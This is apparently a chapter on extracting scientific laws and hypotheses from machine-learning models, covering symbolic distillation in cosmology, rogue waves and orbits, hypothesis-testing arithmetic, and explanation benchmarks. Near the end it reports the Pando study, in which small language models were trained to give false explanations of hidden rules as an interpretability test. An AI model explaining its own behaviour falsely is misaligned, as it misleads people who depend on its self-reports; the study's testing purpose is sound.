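Newton's law is a good test of symbolic distillation because the answer is already known. A new formula is harder to judge, and the main evidence for it is how well it predicts data that weren't used to produce it. Researchers have distilled new formulas for dark matter, the matter density of the universe and rogue waves. All three did well on unseen data, but in some cases those data came from the same source as the training data.

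### Dark matter around a halo

After their force-law tests, Cranmer and colleagues tried a problem whose answer they did not know. They wanted to predict the overdensity δ at a dark matter halo, which is the density there relative to the average:

δ = (ρ − ρ_average) / ρ_average

An overdensity of 0 means average density, and 1 means twice the average. The data were 215,854 haloes from one simulation. For each halo, the network received the positions, velocities and masses of the haloes within about 150 million light years of it.

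With the L1 penalty, only one component of the network's messages carried useful information. Distilling it, along with the node function, gave

δᵢ ≈ C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Mᵢ is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the seven Cs are fitted constants. Heavy, nearby neighbours contribute the most to the prediction.

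The distilled formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed one. But the hand-designed formula was a weak baseline. It had three constants, counted all mass within a fixed radius equally, and ignored everything beyond it. A person could easily have tried a weighting that decreases gradually with distance. The target was also a smoothed density, so the distilled formula's distance weighting may partly reproduce the smoothing the researchers had chosen.

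In a second, more impressive test, the researchers held out the densest fifth of the haloes (those with δ above 1), trained a new network on the rest and distilled it into a formula. This formula had the same form as the first. The table shows the average errors.

| | Haloes used in training | Denser haloes, hidden during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

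The network was more accurate than the formula on haloes like those in its training data, but on the dense ones its error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only 10%. This is likely because networks of this kind tend to extrapolate linearly beyond their training range, whereas the formula remains curved.

The conference referees liked this result, but none of them assessed the astrophysics in depth. In the published reviews of Cranmer and colleagues' paper, one referee said they lacked the expertise to evaluate the new formula. Another, who called the cosmology problem a "dark energy" task, complained that the paper did not explain it well enough. Referees also asked for comparisons with earlier symbolic regression methods and for tests with noisy data.

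The held-out haloes came from the same simulation as the others, so the formula is at confirmation level 2. Nobody appears to have tested it on another simulation. Cranmer and colleagues planned to interpret the formula in a later astrophysics study. Cosmologists have since used the method more than the formula.

### Matter density from moving haloes

Shao, de Santi and colleagues applied the method to the matter density Ωm in *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) and tested the result much more widely. They trained a graph network on the positions and speeds of haloes in simulations run with one code, Gadget. They kept the network's messages small to make distillation easier, then fitted a formula to each part of the network.

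The network estimated Ωm to within about 6%, or about 0.02 when Ωm is 0.3, on haloes from six simulation codes, five of which it was not trained on. The distilled equations were about as accurate.

The strength of the test varied among the six codes. Two of the unseen codes, PKDGrav3 and Ramses, supplied 1,000 simulations each, with varied values of Ωm, and two others supplied 50 each. The last, Enzo, supplied only one, so a correct prediction there can't show that the formula follows changes in Ωm.

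The equations also worked on galaxies from five codes that simulate gas and stars, after the researchers retuned one constant. This is a harder test because these codes model how galaxies form differently. The single-galaxy formula described earlier needed three new constants for each code.

The choice of inputs probably explains much of the difference. A galaxy's stellar mass and heavy-element content depend on how a code models star formation, but the positions and speeds of haloes depend mostly on gravity, which all the codes calculate in nearly the same way. The equations use the relative speeds of neighbouring haloes six or seven million light years apart. More matter means stronger gravity and faster motion, so the link is physically plausible. Shao and colleagues speculate that it reflects a fundamental relation, which is a reasonable guess, but the tests don't establish it.

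The halo equations reach level 3, but only for simulated universes, which could all contain the same mistake about dark matter. They also need each object's full speed, while telescopes usually measure only the part along the line of sight. A companion network by members of the same team used only one component of each galaxy's velocity, which is closer to what astronomers can usually measure.

### Rogue waves

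In *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023) started with 1.4 billion ocean waves recorded by 158 buoys, mostly along the coasts of the United States. A rogue wave is one whose height from crest to trough is more than twice the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is.

To make the data manageable, the researchers recorded only the highest of each run of 100 waves. If p̂ is the chance that a run contains a rogue wave, the chance for a single wave is

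p = 1 − (1 − p̂)^(1/100)

The final dataset had 12.9 million runs and just over 100,000 rogue waves. That makes p̂ about 0.8%, or roughly one rogue wave in every 13,000 waves. Converting p̂ to a per-wave rate assumes that rogue waves occur independently, which is less accurate when large waves travel in groups.

Häfner and colleagues first listed the proposed causes of rogue waves and chose inputs that represent them. They then trained 24 networks on different subsets. The one they selected has two separate parts, whose outputs add up:

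ln(p / (1 − p)) = f₁(r) + f₂(steepness, depth, directional spread, bandwidth) + b

The first part, f₁, depends only on r, the crest–trough correlation, which measures how closely the heights of neighbouring crests and troughs match. The second part depends on the wave steepness, the water depth relative to the wavelength, and how widely the waves vary in direction and frequency. Because the parts are added, a change in r multiplies the odds of a rogue wave by the same factor however steep the waves are. For example, if f₁ rises by 0.7, the odds double.

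This structure matches a physical account. Ordinary waves of different lengths sometimes line up and add together, making a rogue wave when a high crest forms next to a deep trough, and f₁ represents this process. Steepness and shallow water change the shape of waves and make them break, which f₂ can represent. In another well-known theory, rogue waves grow by drawing energy from their neighbours, an effect researchers estimate with the Benjamin–Feir index. The selected network does not receive this index, but its absence is weak evidence against the theory, because the network could partly reconstruct the index from steepness and bandwidth.

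The most original part of the study is that the researchers chose among the networks partly by how little their predictions changed after retraining on subsets of the data. If a network has learned real causes, retraining it only on summer waves, or only on waves in deep water, should leave its predictions nearly unchanged. The researchers retrained each network on 14 such subsets and measured how far the log-odds moved. A typical change of 0.1 would mean that the odds changed by about 10%. The more complex networks predicted better but changed more, which suggests that they were using associations that hold only in some conditions. The researchers picked a network that predicted well and changed little. It was still among the five best predictors on test data that had played no part in training or selection.

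PySR then turned the network into a single equation. The equation kept the network's predictive ability and predicted unseen data better than existing theory. It is a new formula tested on real measurements, which neither cosmology result is. But the unseen waves came from the same buoy catalogue, so the result is at level 2. Retraining on subsets can't expose an error that affects every buoy, such as a bias in how a floating instrument records steep waves. The buoy data also lack local winds, currents and the shape of the seabed. Measurements from fixed platforms or radar would be a good next test.

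### Forces in a dusty plasma

A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), Yu and colleagues tracked such particles in three dimensions in the laboratory and trained a model that predicted their accelerations with an R² above 0.99.

The model needed little distillation because its developers had built it from parts with physical meanings, including the force between two particles, so they could read the forces from it directly. These forces were not equal and opposite, since the surrounding gas also takes part in the interaction. A model with Newton's third law built in, like the one used for the solar system, could not have represented them.

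The inferred forces differed from common theory in two ways. A particle's charge was not proportional to its size, and the distance over which the force fades depended on particle size, though theory usually treats it as the same for all particles. The researchers estimated the particles' masses in two independent ways and the results agreed, which makes it unlikely that the model had mixed up mass and force. This agreement supports the charge result less directly, and another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment to bring that result to level 3.

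### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The clearest failure is the 109-million-parameter transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict orbits. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the network predict the next position in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999.

To look for a force law, the researchers trained the model further on the strength of gravity in 9,000 systems of one planet and one star, then had it predict the force in 1,000 others. They used PySR to search for a formula in the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r between them that matched these predictions, and repeated the search on five random samples.

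| Sample | Fitted force law | Quantities missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | None |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₁ and r |

None of the five formulas contains all three quantities, and three leave out distance. For the second, PySR in effect fitted a constant, assuming m₁ is in solar masses. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so 2.19m₁ is close to zero and the formula always gives about 0.54. The table is therefore better evidence that the force predictions followed no simple law than that the network learned five strange laws.

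The search procedure did not cause the failure, because it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues gave a simple nearest-neighbour model the true masses, positions and velocities. But this control had an easier task. The transformer saw only positions, and a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could hardly have learned m₁ from the orbits. The extra training did include two known forces from each test system, which could in principle make up for this.

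Two other results make it unlikely that missing masses explain the whole failure. In a test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the masses no longer mattered, but the predicted forces were still inaccurate. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, and the fitted law, m₁/e^r, was still wrong.

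### Changing the training, or the test

Several groups responded in 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the transformer received positions. Each of the 7,000 bins started with its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this imperfectly, and the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of 0.86. Without an accurate position for the planet, the network can't easily compute its distance from the star.

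Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for force.

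A standard approximation shows why two positions favour force:

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The two known positions supply the first two terms. To predict the next position, the network only has to add the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This is a neat demonstration, but the problem was easier than the original. The star's pull had the same strength in every simulation, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars had different masses. A network would need at least three positions there, because two reveal where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its star is. Liu and colleagues also did not extract a law. They used probes trained on known forces, which they acknowledge requires knowing what to look for.

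The networks given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than those given two, so choosing a network by its accuracy would have meant choosing one that had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's forces.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the test itself, which involved extra training on forces, damaged what the transformer had already learned. When they trained only a linear probe on the unchanged network's activations, its force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After extra training of the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the force was easier to estimate from the network's activations than from the positions themselves.

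They attribute the damage to narrow data, since every star in the extra training set they reproduced had the same mass as the Sun. That objection applies to the test on our solar system, but less well to the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses for those.

Internò and colleagues also say they recovered the inverse-square law, which overstates their result. Their formula is 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r², so doubling the star's mass doubles the force, whereas in their formula it would leave the 1/r² term unchanged.

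A more general problem is that a formula fitted to a probe may reproduce the relation used to make the probe's training labels. In one fluid simulation, PySR found that the energy was 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct 1.5. But the researchers had trained the probe on energies they calculated as 1.5 times the pressure. The formula shows that the network encoded pressure, but the relation between pressure and energy could have come entirely from the labels.

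Both results may be right, because the two studies also tested different things. A network could contain a good estimate of the force, which a probe would find, and still fail to use it when learning something new.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the original task of predicting the next position but added physics to the training. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. In another, an added component calculated how pairs of bodies move relative to each other. Both changes improved long forecasts on new systems compared with similar models without them. Some versions trained to track how each body changes over time also learned forces better from a few examples. However, the angular momentum labels came from physics the researchers already knew, so they would not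 have been available to someone studying an unknown force.

### Can training leave nothing to extract?

In July 2026, Posner and colleagues used the orbit result and the gene models discussed earlier to argue that training only for prediction often produces a model with no mechanism to extract, so researchers must encourage one to form during training. They acknowledge that scale alone might produce some of the missing structure.

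A mechanism can be extracted from a predictor only if the predictor has learned it. The claim that ordinary training usually fails to produce predictors that have learned the mechanism is worth testing.

The successful cases mostly support this. Cranmer and colleagues limited their network's messages with a penalty, Shao and colleagues used a compressed network, Häfner and colleagues separated the inputs by their likely causes, and Yu and colleagues gave each part of their model a physical role. None of them distilled a formula from an ordinary, unconstrained network. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) gives a related example. A network that first learned its own intermediate features had an error of 1.63 on both training and validation data. One that worked directly from averages and spreads of the raw inputs had an error of 1.55 in training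 but 1.77 in validation, a sign of overfitting.

This pattern could just reflect what researchers chose to try. The force-law experiments are better evidence because they compared networks on the same data. Networks with a bottleneck or an L1 penalty usually learned the forces more clearly than the standard network, but when Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment, half of the standard network's messages also had the right form. Ordinary training seems to make mechanisms harder to find, but it doesn't always prevent them from forming.

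The training target may matter as much as the network's design. The graph networks learned to predict accelerations, which are net force divided by mass. The transformer learned to predict positions, which only requires fitting an ellipse and not learning a force law.

Posner and colleagues also say that equation discovery has succeeded mainly in rediscovering known laws of isolated systems. The matter density and rogue wave formulas are partial exceptions. Both were new and predicted unseen data well, but each only describes a regularity, and people have to supply the physical cause. Neither formula is yet a mechanism in the stricter sense that Posner and colleagues use.

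Researchers could test Posner and colleagues' argument more directly by training an ordinary transformer on the Gadget haloes until it estimates Ωm as accurately as the graph network, then distilling both and applying the formulas to Ramses and PKDGrav3. If only the graph network's formula transferred, that would support the argument. If both formulas transferred, the graph network's extra structure would be convenient but unnecessary.

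## Testing an extracted hypothesis: the order of checks and the arithmetic

A force law, a tumour feature and a pale eyelid margin all need much the same tests once someone has extracted them from a model. The untested eyelid claim is a convenient example. The steps, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are:

1. Write the hypothesis as a measurement. "Paler eyelid margins go with high blood sugar" could become the redness of a thin strip along the lower lid, divided by the redness of the skin below it so that lighting matters less.
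2. Fix the direction and the threshold. Less redness should go with higher HbA1c, and the researchers might require p < 0.05 and an AUROC of at least 0.55 for identifying patients with high HbA1c.
3. Test it on fresh data, meaning photographs that nobody used to train the model, extract the hypothesis or adjust the measurement.
4. Compare the measurement's accuracy with the model's.
5. Replicate the test elsewhere, ideally where a suspected confounder is absent, such as a clinic that asks patients to remove their makeup.
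6. Intervene. Researchers could lower the blood sugar of some patients, chosen at random, and check whether their eyelids redden more than other patients' do.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 take a hypothesis to confirmation levels 2, 3 and 4, respectively. Level 1 is not on the list because it concerns the model, not the eyelid. Researchers can check it at any point by editing old photographs and rerunning the model, which uses no fresh data. Fresh data are limited, so the electrocardiogram team kept data from 40% of its patients in a lockbox.

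### Testing twice

Suppose researchers extract 14 hypotheses, as the retinal study did, and all 14 are false. At a 5% threshold, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the average number of false positives is

14 × 0.05 = 0.7 after one test

14 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.035 after a second, independent test

If the hypotheses are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 51% after one test and 3.4% after two.

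A single test at a threshold of 0.0025 would give the same protection, but two stages require fewer measurements. With 100 photographs in the first stage and 400 in the second, measuring all 14 quantities on every photograph takes 14 × 500 = 7,000 measurements. If the second stage measures only those that passed the first, the total is 1,400 + 280 = 1,680 on average.

This arithmetic assumes the researchers fixed the direction of each hypothesis beforehand. If they would have accepted a 5% result in either direction, each false hypothesis has a 10% chance of passing the first test, and the average doubles to 1.4.

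Testing twice also loses some true hypotheses. If each test detects a real effect 80% of the time, only 64% of real effects pass both. The second test can easily be too small, because effects tend to shrink on retesting, as the retinal vessel measurements did. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about 12.4/d² people. If the first test suggests that d is 1, each group would need 13 people. If d is really 0.3, each group needs 138, and a test with 13 per group would detect the difference only 19% of the time.

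### When the second test repeats the first one's mistake

The figure of 0.035 assumes that chance results in the two tests are independent. Suppose researchers test the left eyes of a group of people and then their right eyes. If the two results have a correlation of 0.5, the average number of false positives is about 0.17. If the correlation is perfect, the second test adds nothing and the average stays at 0.7.

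Confounding does more damage because it isn't a matter of luck. Suppose three of the 14 measurements respond to the type of camera, and the hospital photographs its sicker patients with a different camera. If each test has a 90% chance of picking up the camera difference, the average number of false positives after two tests is

3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 11 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.46

That is about 70 times as many false positives as the researchers expect. Larger samples increase the number further, since the three false hypotheses then pass almost every time. Repeating the test at a second hospital doesn't help if it assigns cameras the same way. A better choice is a hospital that uses one camera for everyone, where the three effects should disappear, or one that assigns the cameras the other way round, where they should reverse.

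### How much of the model's accuracy a measurement recovers

A measurement can pass every test and still explain very little of what the model does. A simple way to compare the two is

share recovered = (simple AUROC − 0.5) / (black-box AUROC − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 removes what guessing would achieve. The first row of the table uses invented values, and the others come from cases described earlier.

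| Measurement | Its AUROC | Model's AUROC | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.28 / 0.45 = 0.62 |
| 42 retinal measurements, for sex | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Tumour cells beside fat, for death from colon cancer | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Slurred heartbeat in lead aVL, for sudden cardiac death | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

Both AUROCs should be measured on the same people, but those in the retinal row were not. The share is also unstable when the model is weak. If the two tumour figures were each off by 0.02 in opposite directions, the share could be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.

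The share also depends on the scale used to calculate it. In the invented example, the share is 0.62, but the measurement makes more than four times as many errors as the model, putting 22 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order compared with 5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the measurement separates the groups by 1.09 standard deviations and the model by 2.33, so the share on that scale is 0.47.

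### A high share doesn't prove that the model uses the feature

Suppose a network detects a disease from the colour of the retina alone. The colour is reddish in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Vein width matches colour in 90% of people, so veins are wide in 74% of the sick and 26% of the healthy, and width alone has an AUROC of 0.74. Width recovers 80% of the network's advantage over guessing, although the network does not use it.

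A high share of recovered performance can mean little. On the public datasets in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026), black boxes had an average AUROC of 0.917, and linear models fitted to the raw data had 0.883. The linear models therefore recovered 92% of the black boxes' improvement over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) without using any information about the black boxes.

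A regression that includes both the model's score and the measurement tells researchers more:

log-odds of disease = a + b × (model's score) + c × (measurement)

If b drops to about zero, the measurement contains all the information about the disease that the model's prediction does. If b stays large, the prediction contains other information too. If c is clearly different from zero, the measurement contains information that the prediction lacks. In the retinal example, b stays large and c is zero, so width can't be the whole explanation. But a network that used width a little could give much the same result.

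Editing the input shows whether the network relies on vein width or colour. Researchers would widen the veins in a photograph, leave the colour alone and rerun the network. In this example, the score would not change, but making the photograph redder would change it a lot. Shifting the colour of every image in the skin-cancer audit was a test of this kind.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

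Even if one model certainly uses a feature, another model that predicts just as well may not use it. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts his worry that two statisticians could fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about nature.

Identically trained models can differ in ways that ordinary test scores don't show. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes identically trained networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Their predicted risks were about equally accurate for the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly for a fifth type.

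Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, tested how regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, affects which genes a model ranks highest. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes, one for each combination of 100 ways of splitting the patients and 100 strengths of regularisation. The most and least regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene *HMGCS2* was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and never for weakly regularised ones. *CCK* was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 2 splits, and for weakly regularised ones in 87.

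Researchers often deal with such disagreement by averaging. Bensmail simulated researchers who each tried a range of settings, averaged the explanations and reported the top 50 genes. *HMGCS2* appeared in none of 50 lists made from a conventional range. A typical list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the single model it most resembled. Where the researcher had centred the range almost entirely determined which model that was, so averaging made an arbitrary choice look like a consensus.

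The disagreement was worse in a published biomarker analysis that Bensmail reconstructed and refitted on 20 resamples of its patients. No refit contained more than 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits.

A better check is to retrain the model perhaps 20 times with different random starts, patients and settings, and drop any copies that predict noticeably worse. Researchers can then extract a hypothesis from each remaining copy separately and report how many copies support the original hypothesis. With image models, whoever describes the altered images shouldn't know what the first model's altered images looked like. Researchers should also average the black-box AUROC over the copies when calculating the recovered share. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a related point about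 medical imaging, where variation between random starts raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

Neither outcome of this check settles whether the hypothesis is true. *HMGCS2* may well differ between tumours and normal tissue even though many accurate models don't use it, and measuring it in new tissue would show whether it does. Conversely, all 20 copies of a COVID-19 detector could rely on the same laterality marker. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tries to handle both problems by estimating how important a variable is when there are many good models and unrecorded confounders.

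If the copies disagree, training more of them won't help much, because better uncertainty estimates do not make an explanation unique, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. Choosing between the explanations usually takes an intervention.

### Climate maps with known answers

Researchers can also test the explanation method itself on a problem whose answer they already know. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea temperature, each with 458 grid points. They gave every point its own function and added up the results to get an imaginary regional climate value:

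F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Because the functions add up, the true contribution of point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). A network trained on these maps explained over 99% of the variation in the output. Its saliency maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions, while those from the plain gradient had almost none.

The gradient did badly because it measures how the output changes with temperature, rather than how much the temperature contributed to the output. If a point's function is 2x, where x is the temperature's deviation from average, the gradient is always 2, but the contribution is −2 when the temperature is one degree below average. Temperatures were below average about half the time, so the gradient had the wrong sign about as often as the right one.

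The study also included a linear model, which explained 65% of the variation. Gradient times input describes a linear model exactly, but the maps it produced for this model had a correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth. The shortfall came from the model, so even an exact explanation of a mediocre predictor can be a poor description of the world.

These attribution methods suit problems where the output is a sum of separate contributions, and they did less well on a harder problem. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained an image network to decide whether circles or squares covered more of a picture. In the examples they show, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 with the true attributions. The best method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, reached 0.8 to 0.9. Layer-wise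 relevance propagation divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.

The researchers then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. The shapes now had a value of 0 and the background −1. Several methods, including the one that had previously performed best, assigned no importance to the insides of the shapes, much as integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns none to black pixels. Switching from kelvin to Celsius could change an explanation in the same way.

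These benchmarks are good at exposing such faults, but a high score on them doesn't show that a method will work on a real problem. The benchmarks need a nearly perfect network, and training one for the shapes test took 450,000 pictures. When the team applied the same methods to atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, they had 2,370 training images and the network was right 62% of the time. The methods gave very different maps, several of them too noisy to interpret, and there was no known right answer to compare them with.

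### Rules hidden in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules they had chosen. Each rule depended on one to four of ten named fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

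An AI agent received ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then wrote a hypothesis about the model's rule. A second AI model applied that hypothesis to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the first model's decisions. F1 measures how well the agent identified the fields in the rule, penalising both missed fields and wrong ones.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation learned | F1 for fields, no explanation learned | Accuracy, false explanation learned |
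| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 65.7% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps paths through the network | 73.3% | 60.2% | 75.5% |

Only the gradient methods helped reliably. When models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them was the most accurate method, at 81.8%. A network that reads retinal photographs can't be asked to explain itself, so the results without truthful explanations are the relevant ones for most of science.

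The gradient methods were much better at finding the right fields than at recovering the rule. With four-field rules, relevance patching raised F1 from 34% to 57%, but accuracy only from 57% to 61%. The knot project followed the same pattern, since people had to work out the formula themselves. This part of the result probably carries over to other models with named inputs.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders carries over less well, because Zhong and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for the original language model, which may have had no features for rules planted later. In the Alzheimer's study, Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the model it was investigating. But the planted rules, with their sharp thresholds and labelled inputs, were much tidier than a sign of disease, so there is little reason to expect a tool that fails on them to work on harder problems without further evidence.

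### Turning an explanation back into a predictor

Selbæk and Hammer's own test, published in September 2026, doesn't require a planted answer. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turn each explanation into one curve per input, read off the curves for a new case and add up the results:

g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

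The only fitted parameter is the constant a, so a sophisticated second model cannot raise the explanation's score. The score is the R² between g and the black box's predictions on new cases.

On 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction when one input is set to the same value for everyone, scored 0.70. Much of LIME's shortfall came from the scale of its curves, since rescaling them raised its score to 0.76. Shuffling the values within each curve pushed every method's score below zero, so the test responds to the content of an explanation.

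The ranking depended on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary of this form when the inputs are independent. On artificial data with independent inputs, SHAP was slightly worse. On real data, SHAP did better where inputs were related to one another, as they nearly always are in medicine.

They also tested other people's quality scores by deliberately damaging explanations. Two scores that favor explanations concentrated on a few inputs rated the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time. Another, called infidelity, rated shuffled curves better than intact ones in 65% of cases. Anyone relying on such a score can repeat this check in an afternoon by damaging an explanation and checking whether its score gets worse.

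This test works on most tables of named measurements, but it measures only how faithful an explanation is to the model. Describing how inputs work together also doesn't raise an explanation's score. If a model computes x₁ × x₂, and the inputs are independent and each averages zero, each curve is flat and the rebuilt predictor scores zero. A drug that helps patients with one gene variant and harms those with another could produce this pattern, and researchers would have to look at the two inputs together to find it.
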